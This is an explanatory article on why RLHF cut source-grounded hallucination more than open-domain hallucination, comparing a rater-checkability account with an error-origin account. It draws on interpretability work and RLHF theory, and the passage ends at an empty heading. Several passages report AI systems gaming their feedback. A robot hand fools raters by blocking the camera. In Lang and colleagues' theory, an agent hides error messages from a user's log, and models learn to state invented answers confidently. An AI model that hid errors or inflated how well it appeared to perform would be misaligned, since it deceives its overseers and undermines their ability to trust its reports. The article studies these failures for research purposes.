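# Experiments that separate what raters can check from how errors arise in explaining uneven hallucination reduction

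## Why hallucination fell unevenly, and two explanations for it

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting which words come next. Some of what they write is false but reads as if it were true. Researchers call this hallucination, and they commonly classify it by whether the model had a source to work from.

A closed-domain hallucination is a claim that the supplied source does not support. For example, a user pastes in a lease and asks for a summary, and the summary mentions a two-month notice period that is not in the lease. An open-domain hallucination is a false claim about the world made with no source supplied. If a user asks who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan did), a model that lacks the answer may confidently name another musician. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions,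 makes much the same distinction between "grounding", which is accuracy with respect to a given text, and "parametric" factuality, which depends on what the model stored in its parameters during training.

Developers have reduced both kinds of hallucination since the early 2020s, partly by training on human judgements of the models' responses. In OpenAI's best-known comparison, closed-domain hallucination fell further. One explanation is that the judges could check a summary against its source but often could not check a claim about the world. The other is that the two kinds arise differently inside the model, and that one is harder to train away whoever is judging. Paying for search tools and extra time for the judges is a good investment under the first explanation but a poor one under the second.

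### Training on human feedback

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that OpenAI used to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage, supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. It gives each response a single score, *r*, and training fits the scores to this rule:

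P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The gap between two scores is therefore the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. In the last stage, the language model being trained, called the policy, generates responses to new prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts it toward responses that score well. The algorithm maximises the average of r − β log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the policy assigns to its response, π₀ is the probability that the supervised model assigns to the same response, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from the supervised model.

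That last stage does not compare responses with the facts. An error lowers the policy's reward only if raters marked such errors down and the reward model learned the pattern. Developers use both people and AI systems as raters.

### The figures that raised the question

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors mark whether responses to closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a passage or answering questions about it, contained information absent from the input. GPT-3 added such information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. This comparison spans two stages of training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, though people often cite it as evidence that RLHF halves closed-domain hallucination. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the OpenAI post that announced the work in January 2022, reports results for each stage. It also gives scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions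 that tend to elicit common misconceptions, where a higher score is better.

| Model | Closed-domain hallucination rate | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 0.224 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 7.8% | 0.206 |
| InstructGPT (after RLHF) | 17.2% | 0.413 |

The post gives InstructGPT's closed-domain hallucination rate as 17.2% and the paper gives it as 21%, but either figure is more than twice the supervised model's 7.8%. Closed-domain hallucination therefore rose during the reinforcement learning stage, which relied on raters' comparisons. The same change can be measured as a drop in the suppression rate, the share of an error type that training removes, which is one minus the ratio of the error rate after training to the rate before. The suppression rate was 81% after supervised fine-tuning, and the total fell to 58% after reinforcement learning.

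It is unclear why this happened. Ouyang and colleagues suspected, from their toxicity tests, that the supervised model wrote very short or degenerate responses, and a short response has fewer places to make things up. Over-optimisation is another possible explanation. The reward model only approximates what people want, and according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, raising its score usually improves the true objective early in training but later makes it worse.

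On TruthfulQA, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning did not improve the score, and RLHF nearly doubled it. This doesn't fit well with any simple account in which feedback fixes errors about a source but not errors about the world. But TruthfulQA is an unusual test of errors about the world, because its typical error is a popular falsehood that the model learned from its training text, and that text may well contain the correct answer too.

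A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the two kinds of hallucination directly. On internal evaluations, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. The report's system card describes different training data for each. For open-domain errors, OpenAI collected ChatGPT responses that users had flagged as not factual, along with further labelled comparisons. For closed-domain errors, it had GPT-4 list the hallucinations in a response and rewrite the response without them, then used the two versions as a comparison for the reward model.

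OpenAI also measured the two kinds of error differently. It scored closed-domain errors using human evaluators and GPT-4 as an automatic classifier. For open-domain errors, it built a reference set from real responses that people had flagged as false, so the test was skewed toward questions earlier models had failed.

We also can't tell from drops of 29 and 19 points which error type training suppressed more without knowing the starting rates. Suppose, for illustration, that closed-domain errors fell from 60% to 31% and open-domain errors from 25% to 6%. Training would then have removed 48% of closed-domain errors and 76% of open-domain errors, even though the closed-domain drop was larger in points.

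One open-domain error with known starting rates did fall steeply between the same two model generations. *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024) reports that 36% of the references GPT-3.5 presented as real were invented, compared with 5.4% for GPT-4, an 85% reduction. The rate of other errors in the references barely changed (4.2% for GPT-3.5 and 4.6% for GPT-4). Invented references are among the easiest open-domain errors to check, because a search for the title is usually enough. This fits the checkability explanation, but GPT-4 is also a more capable model and may have been able to recall more real references.

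### Where the two kinds stand now

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on both kinds in December 2025. In the grounding test, models write long responses based only on a supplied document. In the parametric test, they answer short factual questions without tools, and the test records separately how often they decline to answer. The responses that are neither correct nor declined are wrong, apart from a few that the automatic grader could not classify.

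| Model | Grounding: responses failed | Closed-book: wrong | Closed-book: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 63.8% | 41.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 30.4% | 31.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 41.7% | 16.4% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25.8% | 34.9% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 31.0% | 22.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (Anthropic) | 37.9% | 55.5% | 14.0% |

The error rates in the first two columns can't be compared directly, because Cheng and colleagues kept only closed-book questions that five open-weight models had all failed, while the grounding items can involve documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Changes down a column are more informative, and they do not follow one pattern. From o3 to GPT-5, grounding failures fell by 52% and wrong closed-book answers by 25%, the same pattern as in 2023, when closed-domain errors fell faster. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini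 3 Pro, closed-book errors fell by 36% while grounding failures rose. Whatever caused the 2023 pattern does not apply to every developer's training.

GPT-5 mini has the lowest rate of wrong closed-book answers of all 15 models, and it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. It got there by declining two questions in three. Abstention is a second route to fewer false claims, and developers have moved back and forth along it during 2026. Anthropic reported in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on closed-book questions than Mythos 5 did, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Earlier in the year The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5, as measured by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and put it down to the model answering more often when uncertain. (The firm counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model fails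 to get right, so this does not mean that half of all answers were false.)

Errors about the input have not gone away either. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of 500 prompts that call for tools the model does not have, such as tools for running code or reading a file. The model avoided pretending to have them 84.8% of the time. A rater who knows which tools were available could catch all of the remaining 15%, so ease of checking has evidently not been enough to eliminate this error.

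### The two explanations

The checkability explanation is based on how the reward model learns. Suppose two responses differ only in that one contains an error. If raters pick the accurate one 90% of the time, the reward model should learn a score gap of about 2.2, the log-odds of 0.9. If they can barely tell and pick it 55% of the time, the gap is 0.2, and the pressure against the error is a tenth as strong. At 50% there is no pressure. Raters may get near 90% with a source in front of them, but without one they may be near 50%, since open-domain hallucinations call for "information gathering outside of the session", as Bubeck and colleagues wrote in a passage that *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) quotes.

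When raters cannot check a claim, their feedback can encourage hallucination rather than merely fail to discourage it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that RLHF-trained models can sound confident when wrong and that raters may reward the confidence. It also describes a robotic hand trained with human feedback to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, because raters watching on a flat screen could not distinguish this from grasping. A rater who cannot look up a musician's name is in a similar position, and may prefer a plausible invention to an honest "I don't know". For InstructGPT, OpenAI generally told contractors to skip items that required expertise they lacked, which would have removed some of the hardest factual claims from the feedback.

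The error-origin explanation needs its own terms, because "closed-domain" and "open-domain" describe the task rather than the cause of the error. A source-contradicting error is one the model makes even though the correct information is in the supplied source. A knowledge-gap error is one it makes because it lacks the fact and answers anyway. Training can fix source-contradicting errors just by strengthening the model's reliance on the supplied text, but this doesn't work for knowledge-gap errors. OpenAI described RLHF as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, with limited power to teach new ones, since the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. Even a rater who caught every false claim could supply only the few missing facts that came up in training. For the rest, the rater could only teach the model to abstain, which works only if the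 model can tell which questions it can answer.

On this view, errors can arise during fine-tuning, before raters compare any responses. Lin, Gao and colleagues, in *FLAME*, found that supervised fine-tuning on more factual responses does not necessarily make a model more factual. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters can increase hallucination, with the model borrowing wrong words from the fine-tuning data. Results like these show that accurate training examples don't guarantee accurate answers.

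A finding in the GPT-4 report is difficult for both explanations. Before post-training, the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions generally matched its chance of being right, but post-training significantly damaged that match. The model therefore already had some of the information it needed to abstain, which weakens the claim that knowledge-gap errors are inherently hard to train away. A defender of the error-origin view can reply that ranking four options on an exam is very different from declining to answer in free text. Both arguments are reasonable, and the report's data are not enough to settle the disagreement.

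### Why these figures cannot choose between them

The two explanations are compatible, and both may be partly true. The observations above can't separate them, because in each one a single change affected both what raters could check and how errors arose. Supplying a source gives the rater something to check against and gives the model a fact it would otherwise lack. Errors with a source are then easier to catch and, on the error-origin view, easier to correct, so both explanations predict that these errors will fall faster.

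GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in its original training, and OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training compute and how it built its datasets. A larger model has fewer knowledge gaps before any rater sees a response. The feedback data differed as well. The closed-domain comparisons came from an automated process that could produce near-identical pairs in bulk, while the open-domain ones depended on users noticing a falsehood and reporting it. This partly reflects checkability, because a model can find unsupported claims by rereading the source. But the resulting difference in the amount and form of training data could have produced the uneven gains even if raters had judged closed-domain and open-domain responses equally well.

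The InstructGPT results have the opposite weakness. They separate the training stages and start from one base model, but OpenAI measured a hallucination rate only for closed-domain tasks, so we can't compare it with an open-domain rate. The large fall came from training the model to imitate written answers, before raters had compared any outputs. Supporters of the checkability explanation can argue that the contractors who wrote those answers had the source at hand, while supporters of the error-origin explanation can argue that the model needed only a few thousand examples to learn to stick to the source, as we would expect if the error were easy to correct.

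An experiment that varied the rater's access to the truth separately from the model's would help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could, for instance, hide the source from the rater while the model keeps it, or give the rater the answer to a question the model cannot answer.

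## How source-contradicting and knowledge-gap errors arise

To separate what raters can check from how errors arise, an experiment needs a way to sort errors by cause that doesn't depend on whether a rater could catch them. It also needs some reason to think the causes differ. Research on the internals of language models since 2024 has partly met both needs, though the two causes, misusing a source and lacking a fact, overlap more than a simple contrast between them suggests.

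### When the right answer is in the source

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Within the layers, attention heads add information from earlier tokens, including those of a supplied source, while feed-forward networks (FFNs) add information to each position separately. Researchers think FFNs store much of what the model learned in training.

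Copying from a source depends on attention heads. Suppose a lease sets a notice period of three months and the model has written "The notice period is". A head compares the vector at the last position with the vector at each earlier token and gives each of those tokens a weight. If "three" gets a high weight, the head transforms the vector at "three" and adds the result to the vector at the last position. In copying heads, this transformation raises the probability of the token the head attended to, so "three" becomes more likely as the next word.

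The FFNs may raise the score of a different token, such as "one" if most leases in the training text set a notice period of one month. A token's final score (its logit) is roughly the sum of what all the heads and FFNs added to it. To take invented numbers, the heads might add 3.0 to "three", the number in the source, while the FFNs add 3.5 to "one". If nothing else affects the choice, the model outputs "one" with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 62%, and so contradicts the source even though it is in the model's context.

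In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tested whether real errors look like this. They used Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model from Meta, and responses in which annotators had marked the hallucinations. For each attention head, they took the 10% of source tokens with the highest weights and measured how similar those tokens' vectors were to the response word's vector. This "external context score" is high when the response stays close in meaning to the text the head attended to. For each FFN, they compared the next-token probabilities just before and after its contribution. A large change gives a high "parametric knowledge score".

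Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had lower external context scores on hallucinated responses than on accurate ones. FFNs in the later layers changed the predictions more when the model hallucinated. Both results fit the account above. However, the heads had usually attended to the right passage. In 77.5% of the hallucinated cases Sun and colleagues examined, GPT-4o judged the passage with the most attention to be the relevant one. In most cases, the model seems to have lost the information later. If so, training would only need to strengthen an existing pathway, which supports the view that source-contradicting errors are easy to correct.

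The evidence that these components cause the errors is weaker. Sun and colleagues scrambled the attention of 32 copying heads and, separately, multiplied the output of five late FFNs by ten. Both changes affected the probability of accurate responses more than the same treatment of nearby components did. This shows that accurate responses depend on these components, but not that natural errors begin there. In a more relevant test, they tried to reduce errors without retraining the model, by strengthening the copying heads and weakening the FFNs whenever a running score suggested a hallucination. GPT-4o rated the resulting responses somewhat more truthful.

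*ReDeEP* also reports a result that complicates the error-origin explanation. When the model could answer a question correctly without the source, its copying heads used the source better and its FFNs intervened less than in the hallucinated cases. Stored knowledge may therefore help a model use a source, so a knowledge gap could cause an error that looks like a failure to read the source. But *ReDeEP* compared accurate responses on known facts with hallucinated responses, so the difference in scores could reflect accuracy rather than knowledge.

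### When the model lacks the fact

Without a source or a stored fact, the model still assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some name or date will rank highest. The user sees a false claim unless something inside the model steers it toward declining to answer.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors into many directions. Only a few directions are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. Some directions were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across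 all four types. For example, "LeBron James" activated a "known" direction, while "Wilson Brown", an invented player, activated an "unknown" one.

They then changed these signals while the chat version of the smallest model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost every time, and removing that direction greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" direction made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it declined to discuss without the change. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

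Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in the base model, before chat training, and the same directions controlled refusals in the chat model. Chat training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. This weakens the case that knowledge-gap errors are hard to train away, since the model may only need to learn to decline when that signal is active.

However, the signal is crude because it tracks whether the model recognises an entity, and a model may recognise *The Rockford Files* without having stored who played harmonica on its theme. The researchers also searched for a direction that predicted whether an answer would be wrong. The best one in an earlier Gemma chat model reached an AUROC of 73.2, so it would rank a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model that used this direction to decide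 when to abstain would decline many questions it could answer correctly and still get many others wrong.

In Gemma, refusal seems to depend mainly on an "unknown" signal that switches it on, since strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly. Refusal could also be the default, with a "known entity" signal that switches it off. Half-familiar names are then the dangerous case, because they can switch off refusal when the model has not stored the fact. People usually associate this second arrangement with Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, as the companion paper on method, *Circuit Tracing*, makes clear, the researchers trace the steps in a "replacement model", a more interpretable approximation that may not match the original on every prompt.

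### How training can teach a model to guess

A signal that a subject is unfamiliar is little use if later training teaches the model to answer regardless. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that training a model to imitate human answers does this. In The Decoder's account of the talk, one fine-tuning example asks for the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "Sci-Fi". The model has already learned this fact, so the example trains it to state what it has learned. Another asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". If the film was not in the original training data, this correct answer trains the model to guess a plausible title for a film it has no information about. Labellers cannot easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

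Leo Gao had made a more general version of the argument in 2021, in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. A demonstrator who knows more than the model rarely needs to ask for missing information, so a model that copies the demonstrator also rarely asks, and guesses instead. If the demonstrator knows less than the model, the model becomes underconfident.

Schulman argued that imitation can teach a model how to express uncertainty, and that reinforcement learning could help by teaching it when to do so. But he pointed out that raters sometimes lack the information to verify a claim. His argument therefore supports both explanations, that imitation creates the habit of guessing and that raters who cannot check the guesses may fail to remove it.

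In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when fine-tuning introduces unfamiliar facts. They sorted questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S could answer them, then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts. After fine-tuning, they tested the model on other questions without giving it a source.

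The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm. After 50 passes, by which time the model had learned the whole set, they did a lot. Across all the runs and stages, this formula predicted test accuracy well (R² = 0.86):

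accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model had learned, each divided by the size of the fine-tuning set. Learning unknown examples also lowered accuracy on question types absent from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on where places are could therefore cause errors about who founded a company.

Gekhman and colleagues' study showed that fine-tuning on unknown facts can damage a model's existing knowledge. When the fine-tuning set consisted entirely of unknown facts, accuracy on the questions the model had known best fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Those are not knowledge-gap errors, because the model had the facts before fine-tuning. People often cite the study as confirmation of Schulman's argument that a model would guess when it lacked a fact, but the standard models answered every test question,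 so their accuracy could not show whether they had become more willing to guess.

A further experiment comes closer to Schulman's point because the researchers matched the training answers to what the model knew, which labellers cannot do. They took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, while right answers fell only from 43% to 36%. Kang and colleagues, whose 2024 work Gekhman and colleagues discuss, similarly found that when a fine-tuned model faces unfamiliar questions, it imitates the responses paired with unfamiliar questions in its training examples. These results suggest that knowledge-gap errors respond well to training when the training data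 reflect the model's own gaps.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) examines why learning new facts leads to hallucination, separating types of knowledge and task that earlier studies had mixed. It cites a 2025 finding that after a model learns new facts, the words in the learned answers become much more probable even in irrelevant contexts. On this account, the model overuses particular answers rather than learning a general habit of guessing. This matters for RLHF because rewarding abstention could correct a habit of guessing but would not restore a fact that the model can no longer recall.

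Gekhman and colleagues tested fine-tuning with new facts on only one model. They also used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so their results do not show how quickly RLHF removes knowledge-gap errors.

### Why the task is a poor label for the cause

It would be convenient if every closed-domain hallucination were a source-contradicting error and every open-domain one a knowledge-gap error. Neither is true.

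Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, studied errors on open-domain questions that models could answer. They asked each question six times and, if a model was right every time, asked again with a different prompt. Gemma-2-9B had correctly called a solid with five flat faces a "pentahedron", but said "pentagon" after a prompt that asked for factual and precise answers. Depending on the model, the questions and the prompt, between 4% and 24% of these previously correct answers became wrong. The highest rates came from prompts that already contained false answers, but errors also occurred with prompts that contained no mistakes.

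*To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) reports a related problem with ambiguous names, where a model has to choose which entity a question is about. Models chose correctly 85% of the time on average, and as little as 75% when the prompt gave them less information, although they may well have had the relevant knowledge.

When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to answer factually whatever problems the text contained, it corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, but only 1% to 3% of those made through ignorance. No rater took part, so checkability cannot explain the difference. This is some of the best evidence that an error's origin affects how easily it can be corrected. But the difference is partly a product of the definitions. An error counts as made despite knowledge if the model answers the same question correctly under another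 prompt, so we would expect a new prompt to correct some of these errors. An instruction in a prompt is also a much weaker intervention than training.

Closed-domain errors are just as mixed. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark hallucinations in nearly 18,000 responses from six models. The models used supplied material to answer everyday questions, describe businesses and summarize news. *RAGTruth* separates conflicts with the source from "baseless" information that the source does not support, and divides each into evident and subtle cases. Baseless information was much more common than conflict. In one conflict, the source gave 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, and the response gave 20 to 32.

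Baseless information can be true. Niu and colleagues counted a local officer's name as a hallucination if it was missing from the source, even if it might be correct, though they added a separate label for such cases. A model may take the name from what it has stored or make one up, so the same annotation can cover both true statements and knowledge-gap errors.

| Example | Task | Where the right information was | Origin |
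|---|---|---|---|
| Response changes "24 to 30 weeks" to "20 to 32" | Closed-domain | In the source | Source-contradicting error |
| Summary adds an officer's name that the model made up | Closed-domain | In neither the source nor the model | Knowledge-gap error |
| Summary adds the officer's correct name from memory | Closed-domain | In the model | Unsupported, but not false |
| Model says "pentagon" after earlier saying "pentahedron" | Open-domain | In the model | Error despite knowledge |
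| Model makes up the birth date of an obscure player | Open-domain | Not in the model | Knowledge-gap error |

This also limits what we can learn from *ReDeEP*, in which Sun and colleagues gave all types of hallucination in the *RAGTruth* annotations the same label. Baseless information outnumbers conflict in that data, so their internal scores describe closed-domain hallucination in general and may be less informative about source-contradicting errors.

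### Labelling errors by origin

Labels for an error's origin should depend on what information the model had, not on whether a rater found the error. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) similarly judges a response by whether it was appropriate given the available information, which the study fixes in advance. One of its tests asks for a value that is missing from a supplied document. Three methods can establish what information a model had, and each has a different weakness.

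**Repeated closed-book sampling** tests whether the model has the fact. The experimenter asks the question many times without a source, varying the prompt, and compares the answers with a reference. Gekhman and colleagues used ten sets of example questions. For each set, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers. They classed a fact as unknown only if all 170 were wrong. Simhi and colleagues used one most-probable answer and five samples.

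The number of samples affects whether a model appears to know an answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 2% of random samples. Five independent samples will miss it 90% of the time (0.98⁵), while 160 will miss it about 4% of the time (0.98¹⁶⁰). An experimenter who draws too few samples will label weak knowledge as no knowledge, but with many samples a lucky guess can be counted as knowledge, especially when there are few plausible answers, as with a question about someone's nationality. Gekhman and colleagues checked their "unknown" label and found that even after fine-tuning, the models answered at most 3.2% of those questions correctly.

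Facts that a model recalls only sometimes are harder to classify. They made up about 40% of Gekhman and colleagues' questions, while Simhi and colleagues left them out. Leaving them out gives cleaner groups but removes the questions on which deciding whether to answer or abstain is hardest. Long responses take more work, since the experimenter must first split them into separate claims and write a question for each.

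**Removing or altering the source** shows whether the model was using it. Suppose a summary gives a lease's notice period as one month, and the experimenter confirms that the lease says three months, making this a source-contradicting error. If the model also says "one month" without the lease, and still says it when the lease is edited to say four months, stored knowledge is probably overriding the text. If the wrong figure changes with the edits, the model is probably misreading the document, perhaps by confusing two clauses. For a claim that the source does not contain, closed-book sampling can show whether the model had stored the fact or was guessing.

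This method's weakness is that an edited source is artificial. A false figure may conflict with what the model has stored in a way the original did not. Niu and colleagues warn that artificially produced hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones, and Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts for a similar reason. Removing the source also changes the prompt, which can itself cause an error on a known fact. Because one changed answer is weak evidence, the experimenter should repeat each version several times and compare error rates.

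**Internal probes** are simple classifiers that predict the cause of an error from the model's activations. Simhi and colleagues trained probes to distinguish correct answers, errors of ignorance and errors despite knowledge. The probes were right about 50% of the time with the milder prompts and 60% to 70% with prompts that contained false answers, compared with 33% by chance. This accuracy is too low for labeling individual errors. Because the probes are trained on labels from closed-book sampling, they also inherit its mistakes and cannot check it independently. Probes require access to the model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial models.

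Probes are therefore best as supporting evidence. Experimenters should take the main labels from sampling and source changes, and separately report cases where those two methods disagree. Each model needs its own labels, because Simhi and colleagues found that even when two models both knew the answers to a set of questions, they mostly made errors on different ones.

The labels should also come from the starting checkpoint, the copy of the model from which every arm of the experiment begins, and stay the same throughout. Gekhman and colleagues' results show that fine-tuning can leave a model unable to recall facts it knew before. Labels made after training would wrongly mark those facts as ones the model didn't know at the start.

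## What each explanation predicts, and the experiment that would test both

To test the two explanations against each other, we need to know how far each predicts error rates will fall under a given kind of feedback. We can estimate this roughly with two formulas from RLHF theory, one that turns raters' preferences into reward scores and one that turns those scores into a changed policy.

### From a rater's preference to an error rate

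Let *d* be the probability that a rater prefers an accurate response to one that differs only by an error (0.5 for a rater who can't tell them apart). Under the rule that fits reward scores to rankings, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores is the log-odds of that preference:

r(accurate) − r(error) = ln(d / (1 − d))

The RLHF objective, r − β log(π/π₀), penalises drift from the starting checkpoint. Averaged over the policy's own responses, log(π/π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of that drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, restate a known result about which policy does best on this objective:

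π(response) = π₀(response) × e^(r/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the formula for the erroneous response by the formula for the accurate one cancels Z and leaves

odds of error after training = odds before × ((1 − d)/d)^(1/β)

This has the form of Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the starting model makes an error nearly every time, training needs a large reward gap to correct it.

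In an invented example, β is 1 and the checkpoint contradicts its source on 90% of attempts, which is odds of 9 to 1. Raters with d = 0.9 multiply those odds by 1/9, so the error rate falls to 50%. Raters with d = 0.55 multiply them by 0.82, so the error rate falls only to 88%. The suppression rates are 44% and 2%, and the whole difference comes from what the raters could detect.

The results depend heavily on β. At β = 0.1, raters with *d* = 0.55 would lower the error rate to 55%, and raters with *d* = 0.9 would eliminate the error almost completely, so even a weak preference can remove many errors if the policy can move far enough. As long as *d* stays above 0.5, poor checkability slows the removal of errors but doesn't prevent it. Below 0.5, the feedback increases errors. With *d* = 0.4, the error rate in the example rises from 90% to 93% at β = 1 and to nearly 100% at β = 0.1.

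### What changes when the model lacks the fact

Suppose that when the checkpoint has a knowledge gap, it guesses wrong 90% of the time, abstains 8% of the time and guesses right 2% of the time. Suppose also that raters with an answer sheet prefer a right answer to a wrong one with d = 0.9. The result then depends on how the raters treat "I don't know".

| Invented example, β = 1 | Wrong | Abstains | Right |
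|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Abstention scores no better than an error | 77.6% | 6.9% | 15.5% |
| Raters prefer abstention to an error 9 to 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

If abstention earns nothing, the error-origin explanation predicts that equally well-informed raters will remove far fewer knowledge-gap errors than source-contradicting ones (a suppression rate of 14% against 44%), because the reward favors only the 2% of knowledge-gap responses that are right by luck. If raters reward abstention as much as a right answer, the difference disappears, because 10% of the starting responses are then acceptable in each task.

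Even these figures are probably optimistic. The formula describes the best possible policy on every prompt, given a reward that recognises each right answer. A real policy has to generalise to new questions, and a fact learned for one closed-book question rarely helps with the next. If training can raise abstention on new questions but can't favour right answers over wrong ones, the error rate falls to 55% when raters reward abstention and stays at 90% when they don't. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue, 2026) reports that a grader's knowledge added only about one corrected answer per hundred closed-book questions.

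Abstention also complicates checkability, because a rater can recognise "I don't know" without an answer sheet. A rater who always preferred it would reduce knowledge-gap errors without checking anything, but would also reduce right answers to questions the model can answer. Suppose the checkpoint gets 90% of those questions right, abstains on 8% and gets 2% wrong. A 9-to-1 preference for abstention over any answer, right or wrong, would cut right answers to 55%. Raters with the answer sheet, who prefer right answers and abstentions equally over errors, would raise right answers to 92%.

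### When raters see less than the model

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows theoretically that hiding the source from raters can have worse effects than just moving *d* to 0.5.

In their model, the policy has full information and the rater sees only part of it. From that part, the rater forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever response has the higher expected value under that belief. If *G* is the true value of a situation, standard RLHF learns a different quantity:

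G_obs = the average of G over the situations that the rater thinks could lie behind what is visible

Training then maximises G_obs. If a rater judges a lease summary without seeing the lease, notice periods of "three months" and "one month" may look equally plausible. If so, they get the same G_obs, and training does not discourage the error.

Abstention can do worse than that. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.3. A rater without an answer sheet who thinks confident answers are usually right might value any confident name at 0.8. The policy will then learn to give a name even when its chance of being right is 2%. A rater with the answer sheet would value such guesses at 0.02 on average, so the policy would learn to abstain instead.

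Lang and colleagues prove that, if a given situation always looks the same to the rater, a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't actually best must have at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", the rater overestimates the policy's performance more than before, which raises the policy's score. In "overjustification", the policy gives up some real value to keep the rater from underestimating its performance.

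Their examples involve an AI agent that installs software while the user reads a log. If the user isn't suspicious enough of a clean log, the agent learns to hide error messages. If the user is too suspicious, the agent learns to produce long logs the user doesn't want, to show that it did the work. In small simulations, the level of suspicion at which the agent switched behaviour matched the theory exactly in the first example and in all but four cases in the second. In a summary, the equivalents would be confidently stating an invented figure and adding unnecessary quotations.

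More ratings cannot always make up for the missing information. In the hidden-error example, even unlimited comparisons leave several possible reward functions, some of which still favour hiding errors. In the logging example, the learning algorithm can identify the true values from the comparisons if it is told what the raters believed. When Lang and colleagues gave an algorithm that information in four simulated cases, it found the best policy in three, while standard RLHF found it in none.

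The theory also has an exception that matters for hallucination. If the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly, G_obs gives the same average score as G, even if the rater observes nothing. A rater who knew that the model gets 90% of questions about obscure musicians wrong could mark down a confidently stated name without looking it up. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but a weaker version seems likely, since experienced raters learn which kinds of claim to distrust. Their model of the rater is also idealised, because real people don't compute expected values over everything they can't see. So the theory shows which way blind feedback can push the policy, but we would have to measure *d* for real raters.

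### The crossed design

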